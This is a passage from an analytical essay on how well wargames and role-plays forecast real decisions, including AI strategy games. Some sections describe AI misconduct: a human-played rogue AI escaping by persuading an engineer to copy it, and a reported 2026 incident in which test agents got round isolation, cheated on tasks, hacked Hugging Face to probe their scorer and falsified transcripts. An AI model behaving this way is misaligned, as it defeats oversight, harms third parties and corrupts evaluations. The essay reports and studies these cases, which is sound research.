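The role-players were mostly students too, so they had no more expertise than the students who simply made a judgement. Few people expected them to do so well. When Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts to guess each method's accuracy, the median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

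These results imply a likelihood ratio well above 1. Suppose a conflict has four possible decisions, and role-players reach the real one 62% of the time and each of the other three about 13% of the time. A role-play is then nearly five times as likely to end in a given decision when the real parties make that decision as when they make a different one. An analyst who gave the decision a 25% chance beforehand should raise it to about 62% if the role-play ends in it.

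Much of the advantage of role-playing seems to come from interacting with other people. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 undergraduates to imagine themselves in each party's position and predict the decision in nine conflicts. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60% of the time.

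A facilitator who decides by herself how Congress or an ally would react to a nationalisation is doing much the same thing as the people who only imagined themselves in the roles. If her predictions are no better than theirs, organisers should have other people play those roles.

Role-play also did less well when players had nobody to negotiate with. In a sixth conflict from Green's first study, players acted as the board of a drug company in dispute with its customers, but nobody played the customers. Role-players chose the real decision 76% of the time, compared with 84% for game theorists.

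### Doubts about the experiments

Although there were only eight conflicts, role-players did better than game theorists in all of them, which would happen only 1 time in 256 if the two methods were equally accurate and the results were independent. But Green used conflicts he could get good information about, and these may not represent conflicts in general.

Hindsight could also have affected the results. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers listed the possible decisions after the conflict was over, so they might have written the options or the description in a way that pointed to the answer. In the other two, the football and nurses' disputes, role-players were right 71% of the time on average, compared with about 40% for game theorists and 39% for students using their judgement. Hindsight therefore doesn't seem to explain the role-players' advantage, although two conflicts are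 too few to be sure.

Some outcomes were hard to score. In the pay grade dispute, for example, two or perhaps three of the four options were at least partly right. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, on a scale from zero to ten. Role-players' decisions averaged 6.6 and game theorists' predictions 4.3, while picking at random would have averaged 4.1, so the advantage of role-play doesn't depend on counting only exact matches.

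The lack of independent tests is a more serious weakness. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, defended the first study but conceded that the researchers had a hypothesis before they began. Much of the role-play data came from his own earlier experiments. He also disclosed that he had promised, with the journal editor's permission, to accept Green's paper if Green answered the reviewers' concerns reasonably. He wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work, but he and Green produced the main follow-up studies. Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence (2012), in *Wisdom of group forecasts*, tested role-playing independently, but their groups were forecasting sales, a very different task.

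Another objection, which the blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) attributes to Bolton, is that designing a role-play already requires some knowledge of game theory. If so, an accurate role-play is partly due to whoever worked out which parties and interests mattered. But the game theorists and the students who used their own judgement had the same descriptions, so a good description can't explain why the role-players did better.

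### From a nurses' strike to an AI race

Green could score his role-plays because he knew who the parties were and what they wanted, had a short list of possible decisions, and could find out which one the parties made. An AI strategy game set in 2031 has none of these advantages. Nobody knows who will lead the main countries and companies, or whether anyone has thought of the most important decision they will make.

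AI games also contain many decisions in a row. Suppose players in an AI game get each decision right 62% of the time, as Green's did, and a future depends on six decisions. If the errors are independent, players will get all six right only about 6% of the time (0.62⁶). That is far better than guessing, but even role-play this accurate would usually get at least one of the decisions wrong.

The players' information also gets worse as the game goes on. In the nurses' dispute, a principal negotiator of the real agreement considered Green's description fair and accurate. By the third turn of an AI game, however, the players are reacting to a situation that depends on the facilitator's earlier rulings. A player might respond to a stolen model exactly as a real president would, but the response won't help predict the future if the theft could never have succeeded.

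Avin and colleagues justify their AI game by claiming that role-plays have a track record of "high forecasting, strategic and educational utility" in business, medicine, politics and education. To judge by their titles, most of the works they cite for this are about teaching. They include articles on training leaders, teaching medical students to communicate, simulating security decisions in the classroom and the effect of a role-playing game on students' reading. The other is a well-known book on business strategy. These works may well support the claim about education, but they are an odd basis for the one about forecasting.

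Later in the paper, Avin and colleagues make the narrower claim that role-play forecasts better than unaided judgement "in certain situations", citing an encyclopedia entry by Green, Armstrong and Andreas Graefe. Green's experiments support this claim. But Avin and colleagues also say role-plays suit problems in which the possible decisions are "ambiguous or poorly known". Green's accuracy figures come from conflicts in which the players had a list of the possible decisions, so they can't show that role-play forecasts well without one.

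Organisers could test how well their players predict decisions by having them play out unresolved disputes. For instance, ten groups could play a current negotiation over chip exports, with four possible agreements listed in advance, and the organisers could publish the results before the real negotiators finish. Green called for more research on unresolved conflicts. Accurate predictions across many such disputes would be evidence that the players' near-term choices are realistic, but not their choices about AI systems that don't yet exist.

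### How players act when they know it is a game

A president who starts a war may lose an army, an election or his life. Someone playing a president risks none of these and may find the game more interesting if there is a war, so there is reason to suspect that players take more risks than real leaders. Rubel's example of the small group that rushed American commanders into war in a 2000 game is consistent with this, though the game's directors had put that group under pressure.

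But players aren't always too aggressive. In the water dispute, Iraq and Syria were massing troops on their border, and players could choose war or the bombing of a Syrian dam. Nine of the ten groups instead chose the peaceful outcome that actually happened, in which Syria released more water. The players had a mediator and a clear way out of the crisis, which players in an AI game may not have.

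Instructions can also make players bolder. Avin and colleagues told players in their early games to be realistic but not too conservative, and suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. This is sensible for exploration, because real leaders sometimes do unlikely things, and a player who always chose the most probable action would make them too predictable. But a reader who sees only that a president seized a company can't tell whether the player thought this was likely or unlikely. Players could take a few seconds to write a probability beside each action.

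Another artefact arises because players know that nothing follows the end of the game. Suppose a team that cheats on an agreement gains three points at once but loses one point in every later turn. In a six-turn game, cheating in the second turn would leave the team one point worse off, but cheating in the fifth would leave it two points better off. Each team may expect the other to cheat near the end, so the agreement could collapse even earlier.

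Real governments rarely know that they are taking their last turn. Organisers could imitate this by rolling a die after each turn and ending the game on a six. However long the game had lasted, players could expect five more turns on average, and they would lose more by cheating than they gained. Some games would end after a single turn, so this method suits short games that organisers can repeat.

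Players may also fight the scenario, disputing its premises instead of responding to it as the organisers want. For example, a player who runs an AI company might insist that no company would give an untested system control of its own servers. The facilitator usually has to ask such players to accept the premise, or the game can't continue. She should still write the objection down, because a knowledgeable player who can't believe the opening has given a reason to doubt that the scenario is plausible. But if that player spends the rest of the game trying to prove the point, his moves are weak evidence of what a real chief executive would do.

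### Who plays the presidents and chief executives

Players differ greatly in how well they know their roles. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but fewer knew this about the chief executives of technology companies or the heads of AI laboratories. Some organisers have recruited people closer to the roles, such as the government staff in RAND's exercise and the AI company researchers in the AI Futures Project's exercise. Working at a company probably helps a player judge what its chief executive would do under pressure, though it doesn't guarantee that they know.

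Taking a side can give even an outsider some of the outlook that goes with a role. Green describes an experiment in which Babcock and colleagues gave people identical material about a legal dispute and assigned half of them to each side. Each half interpreted the material in its own favour, and the two disagreed about what a fair judgment would be. If real negotiators have the same bias, a player who picks it up will represent them better than a neutral analyst would. But a role gives players only what follows from being on that side, not the real person's memories, beliefs and political obligations.

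The difference between players and real decision-makers matters especially for China. The best-documented AI strategy games come from British and American organisations, so most of the people playing Chinese leaders are probably outsiders. A Western player might play the Chinese president as an American president without a Congress, or rely on stereotypes from the news. If China steals model weights in most of an organiser's games, that could reflect what a Chinese government would do, or only what Western players expect it to do.

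The students who settled the water dispute had no experience of running a military dictatorship, yet they did very well. Their success suggests that people can sometimes portray a foreign government if the conflict depends on interests that outsiders understand, such as a country's need for water. They would probably have more trouble if the decision depended on how a particular party leadership sees American promises, or on who in Beijing would dare to report bad news. Organisers could test this by having China specialists, including people who grew up there, play the same situation as their usual players.

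Many players, and perhaps the people who design the games, also come from groups that worry about AI risk. *Rehearsing the future*, which describes how a group built its own AI exercise, notes that the group's members came from technical, philosophical and policy backgrounds but "shared the same unease". People from different professions can therefore still hold similar opinions about AI.

An invented example shows how much players' worry about AI could affect a game. Suppose that 80% of people who are very worried about AI would shut down a suspicious system, and 40% of everyone else would. If 90% of players are very worried, about 76% of players will choose to shut it down. In a real cabinet where 10% of members are very worried, only 44% would. Organisers could ask players about their views before the game and report each group's choices separately.

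### A person playing a superhuman AI

Nobody has experience of being a superhuman AI, so the usual advice about finding experienced players doesn't help with that role. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, describes playing a rogue AI in the exercise based on *AI 2027*. About a dozen people took part, with roles including the US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable.

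Adler came up with the AI's plans himself, but he points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one could probably have made better plans than any of his. Dice determined the AI's values, and the result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The pace of progress came from *AI 2027*. The game therefore can't provide evidence about how fast AI will improve or whether it will share human values.

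When a human plays the AI, a plan that works is better evidence of what a real AI could do than a plan that fails. Suppose the player's AI escapes by persuading an engineer to copy it to another data centre, and security specialists at the game find nothing wrong with any step. A more capable AI could presumably do the same. If the player's AI never escapes, that is weak evidence of safety, because a real AI might find a way the player didn't think of.

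Players may try to make up for this by assuming that the AI would find a way to win. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* is one participant's account of a game with well-known AI thinkers and former officials. In that game, the AI openly went rogue, and the players took a few months to shut AI down around the world. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone by manipulating people, hacking or "something we'd never even think of".

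They could be right, but nobody had to work out the steps. If the players would have expected a hidden superintelligence to win whatever humans did, this ending was equally likely whether or not real defences would hold, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The slow shutdown is more useful to investigate, because specialists can examine how long it would take to turn off the world's AI data centres and who would have to agree.

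One person playing the AI with half an hour per round also can't imitate a system that might run as thousands of copies at once. The people playing governments are at a disadvantage too, since real governments would presumably have capable AI systems to advise them. It is hard to say which side these limits favour more. Organisers could give the AI role to a language model, but they would then have to ask how well today's model represents a much more capable one.

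### Experienced players and students

Bloomfield thought that games with inexperienced players had little value for policy. Most of Green's role-players were students, and Green's results suggest that Bloomfield was too pessimistic about games based on short conflicts with a good written description.

Green's game about a nurses' dispute allows a direct but very small comparison between experienced players and others. Twenty groups were made up of students or other paid recruits, and two of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Both experienced groups chose the decision made in the real dispute. If Green counted them among the 18 correct groups out of 22, as his method implies, 16 of the other 20 groups were also correct.

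Two successes are too few to show that experience helps. If experienced groups were right 80% of the time, the same rate as the others, two of them would both be right 64% of the time. If they were right only half the time, both would still be right 25% of the time. Researchers would need a large experimental wargame with many groups of each kind to measure any difference reliably.

How long the groups negotiated may be more revealing. The less experienced groups typically took between 45 minutes and an hour. The experienced groups negotiated for an hour and a half and still hadn't agreed when Green stopped them, so they had to say what they thought they would have decided. This may be because professional negotiators know how much they can gain by holding out. If this pattern is general, AI games with inexperienced players will make treaties look quicker and easier to reach than they are,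 even when the players agree on realistic terms.

Matching players to roles made little difference in another of Green's conflicts. In eight groups playing the steel company's managers, he gave the chairman's role to a "natural leader" and the finance or planning role to someone good with numbers. Five of the eight were right, as were five of nine groups in which he assigned the roles at random.

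Expertise also did little to help people who only made predictions. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports 106 forecasts by experts and 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. Using unaided judgement, experts did little better than novices, neither group did much better than guessing, and experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. Experts might still play better than novices, but organisers shouldn't assume that having experts as players makes a game's outcome reliable.

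Experts probably matter more in AI games than in Green's experiments. His students didn't need to know employment law or the history of the dispute because the written material explained both. Nobody can write an equally good description of an AI crisis in 2031, so the players have to supply much of it themselves. A student might announce that the president has seized a data centre, while an experienced official might know that the president can't legally do this without months of preparation.

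### The choices that carry over best

Players' choices should best match those of real decision-makers when a few parties with familiar interests bargain with each other over something they could face in the next year or two. A choice is better evidence if the player knows the role well, doesn't expect the game to end soon and isn't pushed towards one option by the scoring rules. Choices that a player makes alone deserve less weight, because Green and Armstrong found that imagining oneself in a role predicts decisions barely better than guessing. A human's choices on behalf of a superhuman AI deserve the least weight as predictions, though they can reveal a weakness that people could fix.

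In the invented game set in 2029, the failed treaty talks are better evidence of how real governments might behave than the most striking event, the theft of model weights. Two players with opposing interests argued face to face over inspections, a subject real governments have negotiated about for decades, and the talks failed without a die roll or a ruling from the facilitator. The player who ordered the theft wrote it on a slip of paper, without having to negotiate with anyone or risk being caught.

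## What a single game can show, and whether past games anticipated events

Even with realistic players and a fair facilitator, playing a game once produces only one history. Rubel says organisers run most wargames only once. A single history can support a few conclusions quite firmly, but it is very weak evidence of how likely an event is. Defenders of wargaming sometimes respond by citing famous games that seemed to come true.

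### What one run can establish

A single run of a game can prove a few things, just as walking out of a maze once proves that it has an exit, however many other people got lost. In the invented game set in 2029, the players told a story in which State B catches up by stealing a model, and nobody at the table spotted a contradiction. The run also revealed a possible gap in State A's plan, because restricting exports does nothing about the chips State B already owns. At least one person also thought of recruiting an engineer at the leading company.

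These conclusions don't require running the game again, but two of them need checking. For one, the players may have missed a contradiction. The other, that there is a gap, holds only if State B has enough chips to run the model. The facilitator decided on the spot that it did, so someone would have to estimate how many chips State B has.

John Curry, who researches the history of wargames, found a gap like this by playing a hobby game about a Soviet-led invasion of West Germany, which he describes in *Professional Wargaming* (Curry, 2020). Units without supplies can't move or attack in the game, and he soon saw that the invaders didn't have enough trucks. According to the figures he cites, a Soviet tank division on the offensive needed 1,073 tons of supplies a day in 1980, but before 1973 each division had only 250 supply vehicles. Each vehicle would have had to deliver more than four tons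 a day.

Curry concludes that the attack would have run out of supplies in three days. That conclusion depends on further assumptions, such as how far the trucks had to drive, but anyone can check the shortage by counting. He found no sign that the professional games of the period had included the shortage, though most of their records are secret, lost or otherwise unavailable.

Schelling argued that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. A single run is also enough to reveal one of them, because another player can make a move he would never have thought of. In the 1987 essay quoted in *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling said that games also hold people's attention and let them try policies they wouldn't yet want to propose seriously. But he conceded that these benefits don't make games necessary, since ordinary analysis could in principle produce the same insights.

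Perla (2008), in *So a Wargamer and a Black Swan Walk into a Bar*, recalls a surprise of this kind in InfoChess, a version of chess in which players can also buy deception and reconnaissance. One of his opponents was a rated chess player, so Perla's team expected him to play it as ordinary chess. They concealed their plan and won in three or four moves with Fool's Mate, the quickest possible checkmate. The win shows that the trap could work against an expert but not how often it would, and the same opponents would surely have watched for it in a second game.

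### How little one run shows about probability

If the only run of a game ends in war, the exact 95% confidence interval for how often the game would end in war over many runs is 2.5% to 100%. At the lower limit, a single run would produce a war only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is 100% because a game that always ended in war would fit the result perfectly. If the run had ended in peace, the interval would be 0% to 97.5%.

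Even this wide range applies only to the game, so if the rules, facilitator or players are biased, the real chance of war could lie outside it.

The calculation also assumes that the reader decided to ask about war before the game, but write-ups tend to report whatever turned out to be striking. If a game could produce 50 different striking events, each with an independent 2% chance, at least one would occur in about 64% of runs. Such an event isn't a discovery just because it was unlikely beforehand.

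Perla points out that nobody can rerun a wargame and change only the random numbers, as an analyst can with a computer model. The players remember the first game, so they approach the second one differently. He compares a single game to a single run of a psychological experiment.

Different players can also produce different endings. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that games at RAND in the 1950s ended differently when mathematicians played than when social scientists did, which someone who had watched only one group wouldn't have known.

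### Five lucky rolls

Chance can decide a single run even when the players and rules are good. Rubel describes a board game from a course at the US Naval War College in which a small Red force heavily damaged a larger Blue fleet. Red needed to roll a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and it did so five times in a row. A Blue player complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game".

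The chance that five particular rolls of this kind all hit is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. But in a game with 40 such rolls, the chance of a streak of five hits somewhere is about 0.9%. Across 100 such games, the chance of at least one streak is about 60%, and people would probably retell the game with the streak and forget the others.

Rubel accepts dice for events that really are matters of chance, such as whether a radar detects a ship. He is uneasy when designers use them for everything they have left out. In his example, a missile works mechanically 99% of the time, but the designer gives it an 80% chance of hitting. The missing 19 percentage points stand for factors such as operator mistakes and brilliant manoeuvring by the target. With an 80% chance of hitting, the chance of five misses in a row is about 3 in 10,000. Rubel thinks the real chance that these factors would cause a miss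 five times in a row is probably far smaller.

It could also be far larger, because rolling separately for each ship assumes that the hits are independent. If one fleet in ten has a hidden flaw that raises Red's chance of a hit to 80%, and the chance against the other nine is about 13%, the average is still 20%. But five hits in a row would then occur about 3% of the time, roughly 100 times as often as with independent hits.

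Something similar happened at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where Royal Navy crews trying to fire quickly had left protective doors open and stored explosive charges in corridors. Curry blames these practices for the loss of three large warships. The separate safety rolls in Intelligence Rising leave out shared failures of this kind.

Fixed results would remove the luck, but they would also remove most of the human error and brilliance that the dice were meant to represent. Rubel notes that analysts using computer simulations can run a scenario many times and see how rare a freak result is. A group that has played only once can't do this, so it should at least report which rolls decided the ending.

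### The Pacific war and the battle of Midway

The US Naval War College ran many war games in its classrooms between 1919 and 1941. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later told the college that so many people had played the war with Japan in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. Curry dates the speech to 1950 and says that people cite it more than any other evidence for the value of these games.

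Nimitz's praise depends partly on how many games there were. A large and varied enough collection will include a game that resembles almost any battle. Playing those games may prepare officers very well, but no one in 1936 could have learned from them which battle to expect.

Curry compared the college's 1936 rules and scenarios with the actual war and found important differences. The rules and scenarios centered on a decisive clash between battleships, fought mostly by day, with a minor role for aircraft and no convoys. In the war, air power dominated, most gun battles took place at night and convoys were important. The rules also did not account for a Japanese torpedo with about the same range as a cruiser's guns. Until 1943, American officers attributed its hits to submarines.

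The kamikaze was clearly not the only surprise, although Curry blames the torpedo's absence from the games on poor intelligence, since designers couldn't include a weapon they didn't know about. He also accepts that rules alone don't show what players did or learned, and cites the naval historian Norman Friedman's view that the games probably made a vital difference to innovation.

A less famous result from the same games deserves more credit. Rubel says the games repeatedly indicated that the American fleet would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands to relieve the Philippines and defeat Japan. Many officers wanted to sail directly from Pearl Harbor to the Philippines, and that plan prevailed until the mid-1930s. The result was unwelcome to these officers, and they could check it against distances and supplies. American forces later advanced through the islands, although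 the games may have helped shape the plans they followed.

Japan's Combined Fleet staff also played a game before the attack on Midway in June 1942. In the game, a lucky roll let American bombers in level flight sink a Japanese carrier, but the umpires put the carrier back in play. Historians have treated this as a sign of fatal overconfidence, because Japan went on to lose four carriers in the real battle.

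Rubel thinks the umpires were right to overrule a freak result, because level bombers had generally proved ineffective against ships. In the real battle, dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. The sinking in the game resembled the later event but did not anticipate how it would happen, so counting it as a correct prediction would be misleading.

A question raised during the game was a much better warning. Somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the raid on Midway, which is very close to what happened. Rubel says the planners apparently ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to start again. They didn't even order more extensive searches in that direction. Rubel's source is a 1955 book by Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese officer who was at the battle, and historians have since disputed parts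 of Fuchida's account.

### Vietnam and the Persian Gulf

The Sigma games look like a clearer success. In 1964, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had officials and officers play out a growing war in Vietnam. Bombing didn't make the North Vietnamese team back down, and the American team had to consider a much larger war. The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in March 1965 and had more than 500,000 troops in the South by 1968, but North Vietnam didn't give up.

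It is harder to say how much credit the games deserve. Americans played the North Vietnamese leaders, and American controllers judged what the bombing achieved. Some government analysts already doubted that bombing would work and had said so without playing a game. If the players and controllers relied on the same doubts, the accurate forecast came from those doubts, and the games only presented it vividly to senior officials. The officials did at least have to think about what they would do if the first attacks failed.

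Millennium Challenge 2002 produced a result its organisers didn't want. US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on the exercise, which combined live forces with computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of an enemy state in the Persian Gulf. He used motorcycle couriers so that the Americans couldn't intercept his orders, then struck first with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation.

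The organisers restored the ships and restricted what Van Riper could do next, and he gave up his command in protest. He said they had scripted an American victory, while they said they had needed the ships to carry out the rest of the exercise. People also disagree about whether the simulation represented the ships' defences fairly.

When the United States invaded Iraq the following year, nobody destroyed its fleet, so the exercise didn't anticipate the next war. But it did raise a specific question the navy could investigate: whether ships near a hostile coast could survive a sudden attack from many directions. Restoring the ships for the rest of the exercise didn't make that question less important.

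### Why counting hits misleads

People could compile an impressive list of successful games even if games didn't help anyone anticipate events. If officers played 1,000 games, each containing ten specific events, and each event had a 1% chance of resembling something that happened later, luck alone would produce about 100 matches. A list of the ten best matches would then be almost as likely if games didn't help people anticipate events as if they did, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

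A fair test would also need to count the misses and compare the games' record with how often people who hadn't played would have been right. Curry looked for misses, and some of the most striking he found concern tank combat, which should be among the easier things to model because armies can test guns and armour. He compared four sets of rules for a Soviet T-62 firing at a stationary British Chieftain tank from 750 metres. The chance of hitting and destroying the Chieftain was 6% in an American game, 50% in a Canadian one, 69% in another American one and 96% in a British one.

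The British figure is for a single shot, while the others cover turns of 30 or 40 seconds, so the disagreement may be wider than it looks. If three Chieftains each come under fire once, all three survive 83% of the time when the chance of loss is 6%, but less than 0.01% of the time when it is 96%. Players could make the same choices and win under one set of rules but lose under another.

Whether a game counts as a miss can also depend on when somebody checks, because without a deadline almost any game could still come true. Joseph Miranda's board game *Millennium Wars: Ukraine*, published in 2003, assumed that Russia would deploy perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would immediately send an equal force. In 2020, Curry called its assumptions about scale completely wrong, because the fighting that began in 2014 mostly involved small units. In 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine with well over 100,000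 troops, which made the assumption about Russia look much better, although NATO still sent no army.

Curry concludes that professional games have been flawed "more often than not" in much of their assessment of future conflicts. His evidence can't show how often games fail, because he was limited to games he could obtain and picked out examples of errors. A game can also get many details wrong and still lead players to a correct general conclusion. Curry calls for studies of large samples of old games. He still considers games invaluable for training and for thinking through complex problems.

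One of his successful examples shows how real-world testing can justify trust in a game. From 1942 to 1945, Captain Gilbert Roberts and his team re-enacted recent German submarine attacks on Atlantic convoys, developed better tactics and taught them to the commanders of escort ships. They then examined how the tactics had worked at sea and used the results in their later work, so they could have learned from the next convoy battles if a tactic was poor. Nobody can test an AI strategy game's ending this way, but real incidents can provide a partial check on individual events.

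### RAND's rogue agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About a year earlier, four groups had played Robot Insurgency, RAND's scenario about rogue AI agents. This doesn't by itself show that the game predicted the attack.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two are researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one is at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They explain that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and many of these agents looked for ways to cheat.

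About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, but wrongly believed its automated scorer would check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The harm appeared limited when Hugging Face first reported it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The table compares this with the crisis RAND invented.

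| | RAND's Robot Insurgency | The July 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Uncontrolled AI agents | About 700 OpenAI agents taking a test |
| Motive | Unknown | Mainly to understand the test's scorer |
| Targets | Vehicles, robots and infrastructure around the world | Part of one company's computer systems |
| Harm | 26 deaths in Los Angeles and disruption across the country | Access to internal data and credentials |
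| What came next | Agents spread worldwide and took control of factories | Activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended |

In both cases, AI agents broke into computer systems without being told to, but on completely different scales. The July attack shows that agents can coordinate a serious intrusion without permission, but not that they could take over the world's factories or would want to.

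Smith and colleagues wrote the rogue agents into the scenario before anyone played it, so any credit for the similarity belongs to them. That credit is modest, because people were already discussing loss of control over AI as a national security risk. Robot Insurgency was also one of several scenarios in RAND's series, which made it more likely that some later event would resemble one of them. RAND set its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead, a period that turned out to include July 2026, but it chose that period to make players think about the near future, not because it expected an attack then.

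The players' own remarks are a fairer test of what the game contributed. They expected the government would have to rely on AI companies and network owners for information about an attack. The outside investigation of the July attack did rely heavily on OpenAI, which supplied about 1,300 transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published report. The players also wanted a way to analyse AI systems quickly. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

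These remarks hold up well, although a security specialist could probably have made them without playing. The players' wish for experts who could work out the silent agent's motives came from the script. The real agents, by contrast, left an enormous written record of their reasoning, though they falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

### Grading a scenario is different from grading a game

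Forecasters can avoid remembering only their hits by writing down dated predictions and scoring all of them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for the first part of *AI 2027*. The project found that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so something the scenario expected to take 12 months would take about 18 at that pace.

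*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress at 58% to 66% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, based on its main aggregates. Scoring each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the project considers these a worse indicator. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which *AI 2027* placed in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI in doing AI research, the project expects progress to be slower than that, because computing power and the number of researchers will grow more slowly.

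The project graded its own forecasts, so an independent grader would be more convincing, but this is still much better evidence of foresight than one admiral's memory. It is evidence about the writers' forecasts, though, not about their game, because the current exercise begins after all the events that the project graded. Earlier exercises did inform the scenario, but how fast AI improved in 2025 is almost no evidence of whether players chose as real governments would.

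## What repeated play could show

Organisers who play a game many times can estimate how often an ending occurs in that game. They can also change one assumption in half of the runs and see whether the endings change, or measure how much the results depend on the players, the facilitator and the dice. In the invented game set in 2029, they might count successful thefts of model weights, compare runs in which State B starts eighteen months behind with runs in which it starts six, and check whether thefts succeed more often under some facilitators than others.

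All of these are facts about the game, and applying them to the world takes further argument. A count of thefts needs the most support, because real governments would have to choose as the players did and real thefts would have to succeed about as often as the facilitator allowed. More runs can't test whether her odds are realistic, because they stay the same however often she rolls.

Comparing how often theft happens under different conditions in the game requires less support than estimating how often it would happen in reality. Even if theft is far too easy in every run, it may still become more common when State B is further behind, because a losing state has more to gain from stealing. Applying that pattern to real governments requires an argument that they would feel the same temptation, but it doesn't require showing that the game has the right number of thefts.

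Measuring how much results depend on the facilitator mainly helps rule out claims, because readers can't rely on a result that changes with the person running the game.

### How many independent games 43 games are worth

Runs with the same facilitator tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information than a run with a new facilitator. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they correct for it with a formula that also works for games.

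Suppose organisers have n runs and want to know what share of them end in war. If the runs are independent, the variance of that share is v/n, where v is the variance of a single result. If each facilitator has m runs, every run is also correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. Here r is the correlation between two runs with the same facilitator. It is 0 if the facilitator makes no difference and 1 if all of a facilitator's games end the same way. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent runs that would carry as much information, is therefore

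effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Three people ran the 43 games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed. If each ran the same number, that is about 14.3 games per person. Nobody has published a value for r, the correlation between outcomes of games run by the same person. If r were 0.3, for illustration, the 43 games would provide about as much information as 43 ÷ (1 + 13.3 × 0.3) ≈ 8.6 independent games.

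| Correlation between a facilitator's games (r) | Independent games that 43 games are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 18.4 |
| 0.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3 |

If an ending occurred in half of 43 independent games, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate in the game would run from about 35% to 65%. With 8.6 independent games, the interval would run from about 17% to 83%, so the ending could be either rare or the usual result.

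More games with the same facilitators would hardly help. At r = 0.3, another thousand games would raise the effective sample size only from 8.6 to 9.9, and no number of games could raise it above 10. If 20 facilitators had run the original 43 games, it would have been about 32. An organiser who can run a few more games should therefore look for new facilitators first.

The formula simplifies what happened. The three facilitators probably didn't run equal numbers of games, and ten of the games had more than one facilitator. The formula also corrects only for shared facilitators. All 43 games used versions of one set of rules, so if those rules make races more dangerous than they really are, every game contains that error, and changing r won't remove it.

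### Outcomes that never occur

Sometimes the striking result is that something never happened. Statisticians have a quick way to handle this, called the rule of three. If an outcome has probability p in each run, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

highest plausible rate = 3/n

If 100 runs of a game produce no nuclear war, organisers can be 95% confident that the game produces one in less than about 3% of runs. They would need 300 such runs to lower that limit to 1%.

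In Intelligence Rising, no team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI ever accepted the offer to wait. Suppose one team in each of the 43 games received this offer. If the refusals were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such teams that would wait is about 7%. If the 43 games provide only as much information as 8.6 independent games, the limit rises to 29%, so the refusals could have occurred even if more than a quarter of such teams would wait.

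This matters most for the catastrophes that AI games are often meant to explore. A disaster that occurs in one game out of ten has about a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 independent games, and a facilitator who ran those games may well conclude that it is far-fetched.

### Adding up findings from different games

Few organisers can run a game hundreds of times, but an alternative is to combine results from games that other people have already played. Rubel describes a large military organisation that built a system for collecting findings from many wargames and gave a finding more weight the more often it appeared.

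Rubel thinks the idea could work in principle, but the organisation carried it out badly. The system recorded what senior experts said about the games, when it should have recorded the players' plans and decisions and the umpires' assessments. The organisers of different games also tended to invite the same senior people. An expert with a favourite concern would raise it at each game, and the system would count it as a new finding every time.

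If one expert attends eight games out of ten and warns about espionage at all eight, a summary might report that espionage "emerged in 80% of games". It would be more accurate to report that one person is worried about espionage. In the formula, r is 1 for that finding, so the eight games count as only one.

AI games are particularly likely to share people and ideas because the field is small. The same researchers may advise on one organisation's scenario, play in another's exercise and read the reports of both. A reader who finds the same warning in three reports should check whether the groups shared players, designers or reading before treating the reports as three independent sources.

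Losses are also hard to total across games with different purposes. In Rubel's example, umpires sank ships in one game to test their defences and in another only to generate reports. He adds that players often make careless mistakes they would never make in reality, such as leaving important forces unprotected, and that umpires rarely record which losses happened this way. Without that record, analysts cannot remove those losses from the total.

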